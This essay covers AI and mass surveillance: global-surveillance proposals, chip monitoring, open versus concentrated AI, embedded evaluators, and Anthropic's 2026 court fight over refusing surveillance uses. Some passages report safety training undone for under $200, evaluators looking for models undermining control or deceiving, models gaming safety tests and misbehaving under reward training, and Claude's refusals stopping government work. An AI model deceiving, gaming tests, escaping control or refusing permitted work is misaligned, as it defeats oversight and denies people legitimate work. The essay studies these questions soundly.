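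Goertzel accepts that the Nanny would need something like a world government, which on Caplan's guesses would raise the risk of a lasting world tyranny by about 25 percentage points. The guardian would then have to cut the risk of an equally bad catastrophe by the same amount to offset the added risk.

Surveillance might also produce some of the attackers it is meant to catch. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković argues that totalitarianism radicalises people, and that creeping surveillance could therefore enlarge the apocalyptic residual. He names the effect after a scientist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. There is some evidence that repression has this effect. James Walsh and James Piazza found in *Why Respecting Physical Integrity Rights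 Reduces Terrorism* (2010) that countries whose governments tortured, killed and imprisoned fewer of their opponents suffered fewer terrorist attacks. They studied violent repression, though, and people may react less strongly to surveillance.

Bostrom estimates that halving the residual would reduce the risk from Type 1 technologies by only 5% or 10%. Nobody knows whether devastation would take one attacker, ten or ten thousand, so he spreads the probability evenly across powers of ten. Halving a number moves it less than a third of the way to the next power of ten down. If the possibilities cover four powers of ten, that changes the risk by about 7.5 percentage points. Doubling the residual would increase the risk by the same amount. If Bostrom is right, Ćirković's vicious circle would therefore make a guardian somewhat less useful but would not by itself refute the case for one.

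Ćirković also proposes mapping possible technologies in advance, so that researchers can find the black balls and leave them in the urn. He compares this to a mechanic who can repair a car without knowing every part, because he knows how the main groups of parts fit together. A rough map would be useful for deciding which research to fund or restrict. But a mechanic works on cars that already exist, and a detailed map of the most dangerous inventions would help anyone who wanted to build one. Ćirković presents his ideas as additions to Bostrom's and accepts that in an unlucky world something like the freedom tag might be necessary.

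### Letting citizens watch the watchers

The science-fiction writer David Brin accepted that cameras would spread but rejected a central guardian. In *The Transparent Society* (1998), he describes two future cities with cameras on every lamp post. In one, only the police see the pictures, while in the other, any citizen can look through any street camera and the cameras inside police headquarters. Brin prefers the second arrangement, which he calls reciprocal transparency. He compares it to a restaurant, where diners could stare at one another but mostly don't, because others would catch them staring.

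Brin's proposal aims to reduce the unequal knowledge behind informational power. In 2020 a teenager's phone video of a Minneapolis police officer kneeling on George Floyd's neck contradicted the first police statement and helped to convict the officer of murder. But filming does not always change behaviour. David Yokum and colleagues randomly assigned body cameras to about half of some 2,200 police officers in Washington, D.C., and found no clear effect on how often officers used force. Those cameras belonged to the police, so the experiment was only a partial test of Brin's idea.

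The security expert Bruce Schneier objected in 2008 that equal information does not give people equal power. If a police officer and a driver see each other's identity cards, the officer can search a database and make an arrest, while the driver can do little with the officer's name. Brin can reply that the driver is still better off than if only the officer saw a card. But his city would also let residents watch each other, and someone with an unpopular religion or an abusive former partner may fear other residents more than the police.

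The scheme would miss many preparations for a catastrophe. A person designing a virus on a laptop looks much like one doing homework. If cameras covered laboratories closely enough to reveal dangerous work, they might also show millions of viewers how to do it. Brin's bargain also depends on intelligence agencies opening their files, and they would be the last to do so.

### Watching chips and materials instead of people

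Nuclear inspectors mainly track uranium and plutonium rather than physicists, because a bomb requires one or the other. AI has a similar bottleneck, since training the strongest models takes thousands of specialised chips that only a few companies can make, in data centres that use a great deal of electricity. Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes a way to check for secret training. Each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model it was working on, developers would keep records that let inspectors confirm how they had trained it, and governments would track chip sales so that nobody could build up a hidden stock.

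Inspectors could monitor AI training without reading anyone's messages, but they would miss more of it as methods improved. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the computing power needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. If that continued for five years, a training run that now takes 10,000 chips would take about 55, few enough to hide in an ordinary office. Monitoring training would also do nothing about models that people had already copied or published. Whoever licensed the chips would also have a lot of influence over who could build advanced AI.

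Bostrom suggests starting with limited measures like these in biology. Governments could track key materials and equipment, check the backgrounds of people in certain laboratories, and require suppliers to know their customers. They could also have a few closely monitored companies make DNA, instead of letting anyone buy a machine that does it. The United States already vets people who work with the most dangerous pathogens.

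Watching fewer people also means fewer false accusations. A test that wrongly flags 1% of people would wrongly flag 1,000 of 100,000 laboratory workers, compared with 82 million people if it covered the whole world. Each flag would be more likely to be right if the workers had more opportunity to do harm than the average person.

Bostrom warns that such measures protect against only some dangers, perhaps temporarily. A dishonest buyer can go to a country with weaker rules, and checks on stored germs do not catch someone who builds one from published genetic data. Iraq ran a secret nuclear weapons programme in the 1980s while inspectors regularly visited its declared sites, and they learned the programme's full extent only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. Iraq needed large, unusual factories to enrich its uranium. If a nuclear bomb took only glass, metal and a battery, inspectors would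 have nothing unusual to look for.

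## Is it safer to keep the most powerful AI in few hands or many?

Anyone designing a scheme to license AI chips has to decide who should have the most powerful models. Some people want one project or a coalition of democracies to keep the lead. Others want to spread AI so widely that nobody can use it to dominate everyone else. A third arrangement, roughly the situation in late 2026, leaves the strongest models with a few developers and lets outsiders check their work.

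Limiting the most powerful AI to a few hands protects better against people who want to destroy things, but sharing it widely protects better against people who want to rule. Neither protects privacy by itself, because a surveillance state needs records and computers as well as an AI model.

### Four things a person or government might hold

Owning a model means having a copy of its trained parameters, which the owner can change, duplicate or delete. Access gives less control, since a customer who uses a model through a website can ask it questions, but the company can refuse to answer, change the model suddenly or close the account. Running the model also requires control of the computers it runs on, and using it to watch people requires personal data about them.

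Giving everyone a powerful model need not give them the data that makes it useful for surveillance. The government of a country of ten million people could give every adult a copy of the best model and keep one for the interior ministry. If a resident asked the model who organised last night's protest, it couldn't answer because it would have no relevant records. The ministry could connect its copy to phone records, street cameras and tax files, ask the same question and get a list of names.

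Suppose someone then leaks the ministry's files, so that residents have the data too. If people in the country write 10 billion tokens of messages a day, a home computer that reads 1,000 tokens a second would need 116 days to read one day's messages. The ministry, with 200 such machines, would finish in 14 hours. Residents could pool their computers, but they would have to organise first, and the ministry would be looking for signs of organising.

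| | A company's chatbot | An open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | The company | Anyone who downloads it |
| Access | Anyone the company accepts | Anyone with suitable hardware, or the money to rent it |
| Computers to run it on a large scale | The company and its cloud suppliers | Mostly governments and large companies |
| Personal data | The company, which gains its users' conversations | Whoever had it before |

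A popular chatbot gives many people access to AI, but it also concentrates data in one company, because each new user gives that company more information. Outsiders know little about what happens to that information. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* gives OpenAI a zero for disclosing how it acquires training data, although the company says its o3 model was trained partly on information its users provided.

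### Keeping the lead

Amodei proposes an "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies would control chips and offer to share the benefits of AI. He hopes that even the coalition's worst adversaries would eventually prefer accepting the offer to competing. The plan should also hinder foreign surveillance states. An autocracy without enough chips would struggle to use AI to monitor all its citizens' messages, and it could not use a lead in AI to impose its system on other countries.

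The first argument is weaker, because much surveillance needs only modest technology. Moscow's police were already using face recognition to find protesters in 2021. The second argument is serious, because if someone is going to have a decisive advantage, most people would rather it were a group of governments that voters can remove.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, went further in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected the US government to take over the building of superintelligence and thought it should. He argued that a start-up could not protect such a model from foreign spies, and that nobody should want its chief executive to command the equivalent of an army. A government project, he thought, would at least answer to courts, Congress and a military chain of command that had survived for centuries.

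Both plans assume that these restraints still work on people who control the strongest AI. They might not, since a head of state with loyal AI could attempt a coup without soldiers. Amodei accepts part of this in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), where he lists AI companies and democracies that are competitive in AI among those that might use the technology to seize power.

A single project would also remove some of the rivals best placed to notice a problem. If three companies had similar models, each could examine the others' products for hidden loyalties. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), from the research group Forethought, concludes that merging the American companies might reduce the race between them but intensify the race with China, and that a single project might be easier to guard but would attract more determined thieves. It opposes a merger mainly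 because one project would have far more power than any of several competing ones.

The history of nuclear weapons gives the strategy limited support. The United States was the only country with them from 1945 until August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested a bomb that drew on designs stolen by the physicist Klaus Fuchs and others. It is encouraging that America did not use those four years to conquer the world, but it also failed to keep its monopoly. The current lead in AI models may be much shorter. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reports that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, put its V4 model three to six months behind the best ones. The coalition might do better at keeping its lead in computers, because data centres, unlike models, cannot be stolen by copying files.

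Allies can also help each other evade their own laws. In 2013 Ball reported in the *Guardian* that Britain had agreed in 2007 to let the National Security Agency store and analyse phone numbers, email addresses and other details of British people it was not targeting. British voters did not know about the agreement, so they could not hold their government to account for it. A coalition built around shared AI would have many more opportunities for such deals.

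### Spreading AI widely

Goertzel once proposed an AI that would watch over the whole world, but he has spent much of his career arguing against central control. In *Superintelligence*, a long review of Bostrom's book of that name, Goertzel (2015) objected to an "elitist strain" in Bostrom and Yudkowsky, who thought it might be best if a small group developed advanced AI. He believed they had shown that disaster was possible but had written as though it were likely. He said their arguments applied to AI systems that single-mindedly maximise a reward, whereas he expected intelligence to develop more openly, by interacting with a complicated world.

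That last point has not held up well. Developers now train their leading models partly by rewarding them, and Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing this kind of training after a wave of incidents in which models misbehaved. However, his objection to a secretive elite does not depend on that point.

In 2017 Goertzel co-founded SingularityNET, an online marketplace where anyone can offer an AI service and other people or programs can pay for it with digital tokens. A blockchain, a shared record that no single company controls, tracks the payments. A government that wanted everyone's questions couldn't get them from one central office. But somebody's computer still has to process each question, and the computer's owner may be able to read it. Where token holders vote on how to run such a network, people who can afford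 more tokens usually have more say. The strongest models also still come from companies with enormous data centres, so a marketplace may give more people access to AI but not the ability to build it.

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed a more developed plan, "d/acc", in *My techno-optimism* (2023). The *d* can stand for defensive, decentralised or democratic, and "acc" is short for acceleration. He wants people to speed up technologies that make it easier to protect oneself than to attack others. His examples include better air filters, vaccines against engineered diseases, software that can be proved free of certain flaws, and Community Notes, which shows a correction on the social network X only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

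Better defences would weaken Bostrom's case for global surveillance, because governments would have less reason to monitor what everyone does in private. Buterin thinks free societies have often done well where the land favoured defenders, as in the Swiss mountains. In nine Twitter polls, he also asked whether people would rather delay advanced AI for a decade or let one group monopolise it. Most respondents chose the delay every time, whether the group was a company, a government or an international body, though people who follow a cryptocurrency founder are unusually likely to distrust central authority.

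The plan assumes that defence can keep up with attack, but a vaccine has to reach billions of people, while an attacker needs to release a virus only once. The plan also works better against criminals than against one's own government. Encryption can hide what a message contains, but a government can still see people's faces in the street and require them to file tax returns.

Even Buterin would keep a central switch for emergencies. In *d/acc: one year later* (2025), he suggested that large AI chips might need fresh permission each week from three international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. The bodies could cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two. Because the same signature would unlock every chip, they could not shut down an enemy's machines while leaving their own running. This is a clever way to limit favouritism by a central power,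 but it only works if nobody has a large stock of chips without the lock.

Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, wants to give each person their own assistant. In *Personal Superintelligence* (2025), he contrasted this with other companies' plans to direct superintelligence centrally and automate all valuable work, after which people would live on its output. He thinks the most useful assistant would be one that "knows us deeply", and expects people to wear glasses that see and hear what they do all day.

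Billions of people would then have access to superintelligence, which would make it harder for a small elite to outthink everyone. But if Meta owned the model, ran the computers and stored what the glasses recorded, it would hold three of the four things in the table. Bostrom's "freedom tag" and Zuckerberg's glasses would collect much the same information. The most important differences are that people could take the glasses off and that no officer would be watching. A court order, a new law or a change in Meta's business could let an officer watch without any change to the hardware.

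### Publishing the model itself

Open-weight models go further because they spread ownership. Someone who runs one at home leaves no record of their questions with any company, and no government can order a company to switch the model off. Researchers can also examine it directly for biases or hidden behaviour. For a dissident, a free model on a private machine may be safer than a better one that sends every question to a foreign data centre.

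The machine needs enough memory to hold the model, though. DeepSeek's V3 model, published in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters. At one byte each, they take up 671 gigabytes, about forty times the memory of a laptop with 16 gigabytes. Smaller models run on laptops, so ordinary people get private access mainly to weaker AI.

Publishing a model's weights also spreads tools for surveillance. Open-weight models were among the best at identifying anonymous people in the *AgentDoxx* experiment, and a stalker could download one. In *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025), OpenAI described banning accounts, apparently from China, that had used ChatGPT to work on software for monitoring social media posts about protests in Western countries. The software seemed to run on open-weight models, including a version of Meta's Llama. Meta could not cut off access as OpenAI had, because people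 can keep running copies of Llama they have already downloaded.

Safeguards in a published model don't last long either. *BadLlama* (Gade, Lermen and colleagues, 2023) showed that the safety training of one Llama model could be undone for less than $200 while keeping most of its abilities. If a company discovers a dangerous ability after publishing a model, it can warn people but can't withdraw the model.

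Defenders of open weights reply that critics should count only the danger that open models add. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) pointed out that many studies of misuse never compared open models with what people could already do using search engines or closed models. This is a fair test, and for surveillance the added danger depends on who is watching. Open models give China's government little it would otherwise lack, because Chinese companies can build their own, but they help a poor dictatorship or a jealous former partner a great deal.

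### How many owners are safe?

Whether powerful AI is safer in few hands or many depends on how likely someone is to misuse it and whether others could stop them. Suppose each owner of very powerful AI has an independent 5% chance of trying to do something terrible with it. With one owner, the chance of an attempt is 5%, but nobody else is strong enough to resist. With more owners, an attempt is more likely, but the others may be able to stop it.

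| Owners | Chance that at least one tries | Share of attempts the others must stop to keep the overall risk at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | None |
| 5 | 23% | 80% |
| 20 | 64% | 95% |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | 99.9% |

*The 5% chance is illustrative.*

If each owner is equally likely to misuse the AI, five owners are safer than one only if they can stop more than four in five of each other's attempts. That is plausible for a seizure of power, because someone who wants to rule has to defeat all the others, who have a strong reason to join forces. It is much less plausible for an engineered disease, because other people's AI models might help treat it but could not undo its release. So a person's view of the right number of owners should depend partly on whether they fear tyranny or mass murder more.

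Neither the case for few hands nor the case for many fully covers mass surveillance. A government can watch its own people without defeating any foreign rival, and American AI doesn't stop the Russian government from watching people in Moscow. Twenty countries might each have a superintelligence and each run a perfect surveillance state. Rivals protect citizens only if they operate inside the same country and have some power over whoever is watching, as courts, newspapers and opposition parties do.

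### Embedded evaluators

The third arrangement is to leave the strongest models to a few developers, at least for now, while trying to prevent them from building those models in secret. Outsiders who knew what a company's models could do might warn the public before the company or its government customers gained an overwhelming advantage. This assumes that the outsiders can see enough, that they will report it, and that somebody will act on their reports.

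Anthropic began giving six METR staff what it calls employee-like access in October 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company wants to narrow the gap between what it and evaluators know about its systems. It also mentions the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. The METR staff have company laptops, desks and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk team, according to Dmytro Syzov's Ukrainian report on the agreement (2026). Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can remove certain categories of information, such as customer data, legal advice and details of its model design. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

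These terms are better than the ones METR accepted when it reviewed Anthropic's August risk report. METR disclosed that Anthropic then had the right to remove anything that was not already public. The team behind the recent study of Anthropic's research was also small, the equivalent of two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

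OpenAI announced a more limited programme in November. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors, each with its own subject. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says six Apollo staff will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine human control over themselves or their successors. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) and plans to test its monitoring again. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will help OpenAI's researchers find faults during training.

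The fourth assessor, the nonprofit Transluce, has published its terms in unusual detail. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work on how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and manipulation. Transluce's staff can read models' unedited reasoning. OpenAI approves each member of the team, decides whether to grant further access, and may ask Transluce to remove confidential information. Transluce cannot publish anything about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Its full findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

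Transluce may examine a superior model that only a few people can use, but the ban on publishing means the public will not hear what it finds. The ban therefore matters a great deal to the danger that those few people will use the model to seize power.

Altman had promised in September that evaluators would get "employee-like access". MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, the founder of a safety research group, who complained that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list. Transluce calls its own access "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz (2026),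 in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, seems right that people should welcome the programme, since nobody forced OpenAI to do it, and also say plainly that it falls short of Altman's promise.

Outside testing can find faults. In October METR reported that OpenAI had not been monitoring its reinforcement-learning runs when an outside test of its systems began. Nobody outside the company would otherwise have known about the gap. OpenAI now monitors all of these runs.

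### Can the checkers be captured or kept in the dark?

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, the newsletter writer SE Gyges (2026) argues that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to step aside from an audit. Anthropic can also withdraw any authority that METR has.

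METR's published work weakens the first complaint. METR takes no payment from the companies, and it told readers that Anthropic's July models might have crossed a warning threshold and that the company had removed most of the best evidence. A captured evaluator would probably have said less. The second complaint is correct. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners regulators place inside large banks, but bank examiners have legal authority, and a regulator can order a bank to change what it does.

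Even that does not guarantee independence. After the 2008 financial crisis, the New York branch of the US central bank asked David Beim, a finance professor, to find out why its examiners had missed so much. His 2009 report described a culture in which examiners deferred too much to the banks they supervised. Similar ties are forming in AI. In the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), the chair of a parliamentary committee called Matt Clifford's plan to keep leading a British public research agency while taking a global lobbying job at Anthropic a clear conflict of interest.

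Elected politicians have also had trouble getting information. On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs another Commons committee, asked Anthropic for METR's full report on the company's research. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland refused. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, explained that the missing material could help other developers move faster, and accepted that withholding it makes it "hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026), in a letter with the same title, replied the same day that the risk of publishing the material was no reason to refuse him a confidential copy, and asked for one by 11 December.

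Anthropic's reason is legitimate, because publishing methods for speeding up AI research might worsen the AI race. But Byrne's answer addresses this concern, unless the company doubts that a parliamentary committee would keep the information confidential. So far, a private nonprofit has seen evidence about a possible danger to the public, but the public's representatives have not.

Government testing is voluntary too. In September, Ruberry reported that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to Britain's AI safety institute (*Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, 2026).

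Cotra thinks talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature because companies do not yet make standard claims about risk that anyone could check. Unlike in accounting, there is no agreed method for the checks: nobody has a settled way to measure whether a model would try to escape human control, and a model may do well on a safety test because it was trained to pass.

### Audits, limits and an international compact

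In July 2026, Illinois became the first American state to adopt a law requiring independent audits of large AI developers. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes the law in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Developers can cancel METR's arrangement but not these annual audits, which don't begin until 2028. If Anthropic keeps improving its models at the pace METR measured, it will make progress before then that would have taken more than two years at the old rate.

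The law resembles California's SB 53, which defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve something like help with a weapon of mass destruction or a model escaping its developer's control. An auditor using a definition like that would have no reason to object to a system that read every citizen's messages but hurt nobody directly.

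On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, suggested that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Before passing each limit, a company would have to show that its safeguards were good enough. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the two men would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

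Their proposed measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text, with lower numbers meaning better predictions. A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic answered in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. A company could use reinforcement learning to make its model far better at planning or hacking while keeping its perplexity above the limit.

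Anthropic prefers a different kind of limit. According to White's letter, Amodei has called for a legal "speed limit" on AI systems that improve themselves, so that people stay involved in developing them.

Either limit might make it harder for one group to seize power, because rivals would have time to catch up. But neither would do much about surveillance. GPT-4 could already infer a stranger's home city from their comments in 2023, and every proposed ceiling would allow far more capable models than that.

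Britain wants governments to agree on rules. Andy Burnham, the prime minister, proposed a "Manchester Compact" on the same day as Altman and Brockman's announcement, and plans to pursue it through Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. According to the Prime Minister's Office, it would cover human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use. No country has signed the compact yet. In UK Parliament's *USA: Anthropic* (2026), a written answer to an MP, the government said it would publish details of new international technical standards before the G20 meets in Miami.

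The G20 includes China and Russia, so a G20 compact could be far more useful than a promise among allies. Their membership could also limit what the group agrees to. For example, Moscow's police would have no trouble accepting a rule that humans must oversee AI, because human officers already make the arrests.

| Check | What outsiders can see | What they can stop |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal tools and risk evidence, some of which the public never sees | Nothing |
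| OpenAI's four assessors | Selected models, training runs and tests | Nothing |
| Illinois audits, from 2028 | What the law requires developers to show an auditor | Not yet clear, but developers cannot opt out |
| Altman and Brockman's limits | A score for each model, and evidence of safeguards | Further development, if companies agree and keep their word |
| Manchester Compact | Risks and incidents, if countries agree | Nothing so far |

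None of the five is designed to detect mass surveillance. METR's own plan for such assessments, *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, covers whether models misbehave, whether they could get away with it, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These are sensible questions about machines that disobey. Answering them would reveal part of a plot to seize power, such as a model that secretly worked against its developer's other staff, and measuring the speedup might show that one company was pulling dangerously far ahead. But the plan doesn't cover who may give the models orders or what a government customer does with them.

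A police ministry could therefore buy a model that had passed all of these checks and use it to read the country's messages and produce an accurate list of people who opposed the government. While doing this, the model would still be honest with its owners, never try to escape, and stay below any agreed limit on its abilities.

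## Can an AI company refuse to take part in mass surveillance?

A company that sells an AI model might stop a police ministry from using it to read a country's messages, even if no audit or treaty does. In 2026 the American company Anthropic refused to let the US Department of War (as the Department of Defense has called itself since September 2025) use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans. The department responded by excluding Claude from its supply chain.

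The dispute suggests that an American company can refuse, but that the government can punish it heavily for doing so. The courts are still deciding whether that punishment was legal. The refusal also did not stop the department from buying AI elsewhere.

### From a usage policy to a blacklist

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the terms, which were looser than those for the public. By January 2026 they allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but they always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare", meaning weapons that choose and kill targets without a human decision. The surveillance ban did not cover foreigners, so it protected only about 4% of the world's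 people.

For two years the department did not treat these limits as a danger. It gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement worth up to $200 million with the company.

That autumn, the department told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept the two bans. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

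Amodei spent the winter exchanging draft clauses with Emil Michael, an under secretary at the department. He argued that AI enables new kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. He also offered several times to help the department move to another supplier.

When Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. Otherwise he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might instead use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence requires. The two threats contradict each other, because together they imply that Claude is both too dangerous to use and too important to do without.

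Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the military and some other agencies six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. On 3 March he formally determined that Claude was a supply-chain risk. The following morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

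### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth used two laws, and Congress lets only the D.C. Circuit, an appeals court in Washington, review decisions under the second. Anthropic therefore sued in two courts on 9 March.

| | District court in California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of a 2018 act on supply-chain security |
| What counts as a risk | An "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise "subvert" a national security system | "Any person" may sabotage or otherwise "manipulate" a product so as to disrupt its use |
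| What the court reviewed | The first designation, Trump's order to all agencies and Hegseth's ban on dealings with contractors | The exclusion of Claude from the department's own supply chain |
| Ruling | Unlawful (27 August) | Lawful, by 2 to 1 (25 September) |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it, in violation of the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The government's whole written case was a four-page memo in which Michael wrote that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin held that the memo and the angry public posts by Trump and Hegseth showed that Anthropic's speech was a substantial motive for the government's actions. The government then had to prove that it would have done the same if Anthropic had kept quiet, and she found that it had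 not proved this.

Michael also warned in the memo that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation. Anthropic gave unrebutted evidence that it cannot alter or shut down a model once the department is running it, and cannot see what the department asks it. Lin thought a hearing beforehand would have cleared up this mistake, and that denying Anthropic one violated its right to due process. She also held that § 3252 gave Hegseth no power to make contractors boycott the company, but she left the department free to choose another supplier.

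The D.C. Circuit's majority, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, applied a broader law. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes their view that the definition of a risk "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The company trains Claude to refuse some tasks. According to the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), those restrictions had stopped government users' work more than once. Lin's order describes one such incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

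The majority also relied on a dispute over a military operation abroad, which press reports identified as the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. An Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about the use of Claude in the operation, and Michael wrote that the question raised doubts about whether the software would keep working. Amodei had told the department before the designation that Anthropic did not object to that use.

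It also didn't matter to the majority that Anthropic has no remote "kill switch", because the department would need new versions of Claude, and Anthropic shapes how each one behaves through training. That concern is fair, since testing cannot reveal everything a model might do. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May. But every rival model has the same problem, and the government conceded in California that Claude itself was no riskier than the others.

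The two courts interpreted the same events in opposite ways on free speech. The majority, whose reasoning is reprinted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), said that Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI since its founding, yet the department kept giving it work and acted only when it refused a contract term. Lin pointed out that Anthropic had long had the same restrictions, and that nobody mentioned a supply-chain risk until the argument became public.

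Both accounts are plausible because Amodei's statement of 26 February was both a refusal and a criticism. The result therefore depended heavily on which side had the burden of proof. Lin made the government show that it would have acted even without the criticism, whereas the majority faulted Anthropic for failing to show that its speech was the cause. Lin was also judging much harsher measures. It is easier to believe that the military dropped Claude over a contract term than that a housing finance agency had to do so as well.

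### Henderson's dissent and the appeal

Judge Karen Henderson would have ruled for Anthropic without reaching the free-speech question. Because the law lists "manipulate" alongside "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", she took the word to mean something deliberately subversive and deceptive, not a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions the government disliked. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. Kevin Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also thinks the majority relied too much on a dictionary and too little on what Congress said the law was for.

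Henderson's reading seems more natural. Under the majority's definition, a company whose drones won't fly near airports would also be "manipulating" its product to deny its use. The majority could reply that the law also requires the secretary to find that an exclusion is necessary for national security and that no milder measure is reasonably available. But it let Hegseth make "a clean break" without looking at each use of Claude, which makes that requirement a rather weak safeguard.

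On 13 October Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). A week later the former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians backed the request (Law360, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). The court had still not answered by 20 November, when Samuel Morse predicted that it would probably agree (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). He noted that it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

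In the meantime the exclusion stands, and Anthropic may lose business from contractors as well as from the department. Government lawyers told Lin that the first designation would not stop contractors from using Claude for other work, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. But Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* summarises later advice from lawyers at the firm Blank Rome, who suggested after the D.C. ruling that contractors assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products altogether. A cautious contractor may well switch to another AI model to avoid the legal risk.

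Even a complete victory for Anthropic might not establish a general right to refuse. Lin protected Anthropic's right to talk about the limits it sets. But as Matthew Guariglia (2026) points out in *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic*, she did not decide whether a company's choices about how people may use its technology are themselves protected speech.

### Should a supplier or the government decide?

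Amodei defends refusing on the grounds that the law has not caught up with the technology. Existing privacy rules do little to limit an agency that can read everything it holds, including data it may have bought. By the time Congress acts, a supplier that waited for it may have already helped build the surveillance system.

The word "lawful" also gives less protection than it seems to, because the government is usually the first to decide what it means. The National Security Agency (NSA) collected records of most Americans' phone calls for years under a secret interpretation of the Patriot Act. In 2015 a federal appeals court held that the act had never authorised this. Before the ruling, a supplier bound by an "any lawful use" clause would have had little ground for refusing to help.

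Guariglia's organisation, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, argues that the government should not penalise companies for declining to conduct mass surveillance. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic even though their employers compete with it. A supplier's refusal also resembles the refusals by soldiers and officials that have limited rulers in the past. If AI replaces the clerks who might have objected, its makers will be among the few people still able to object.

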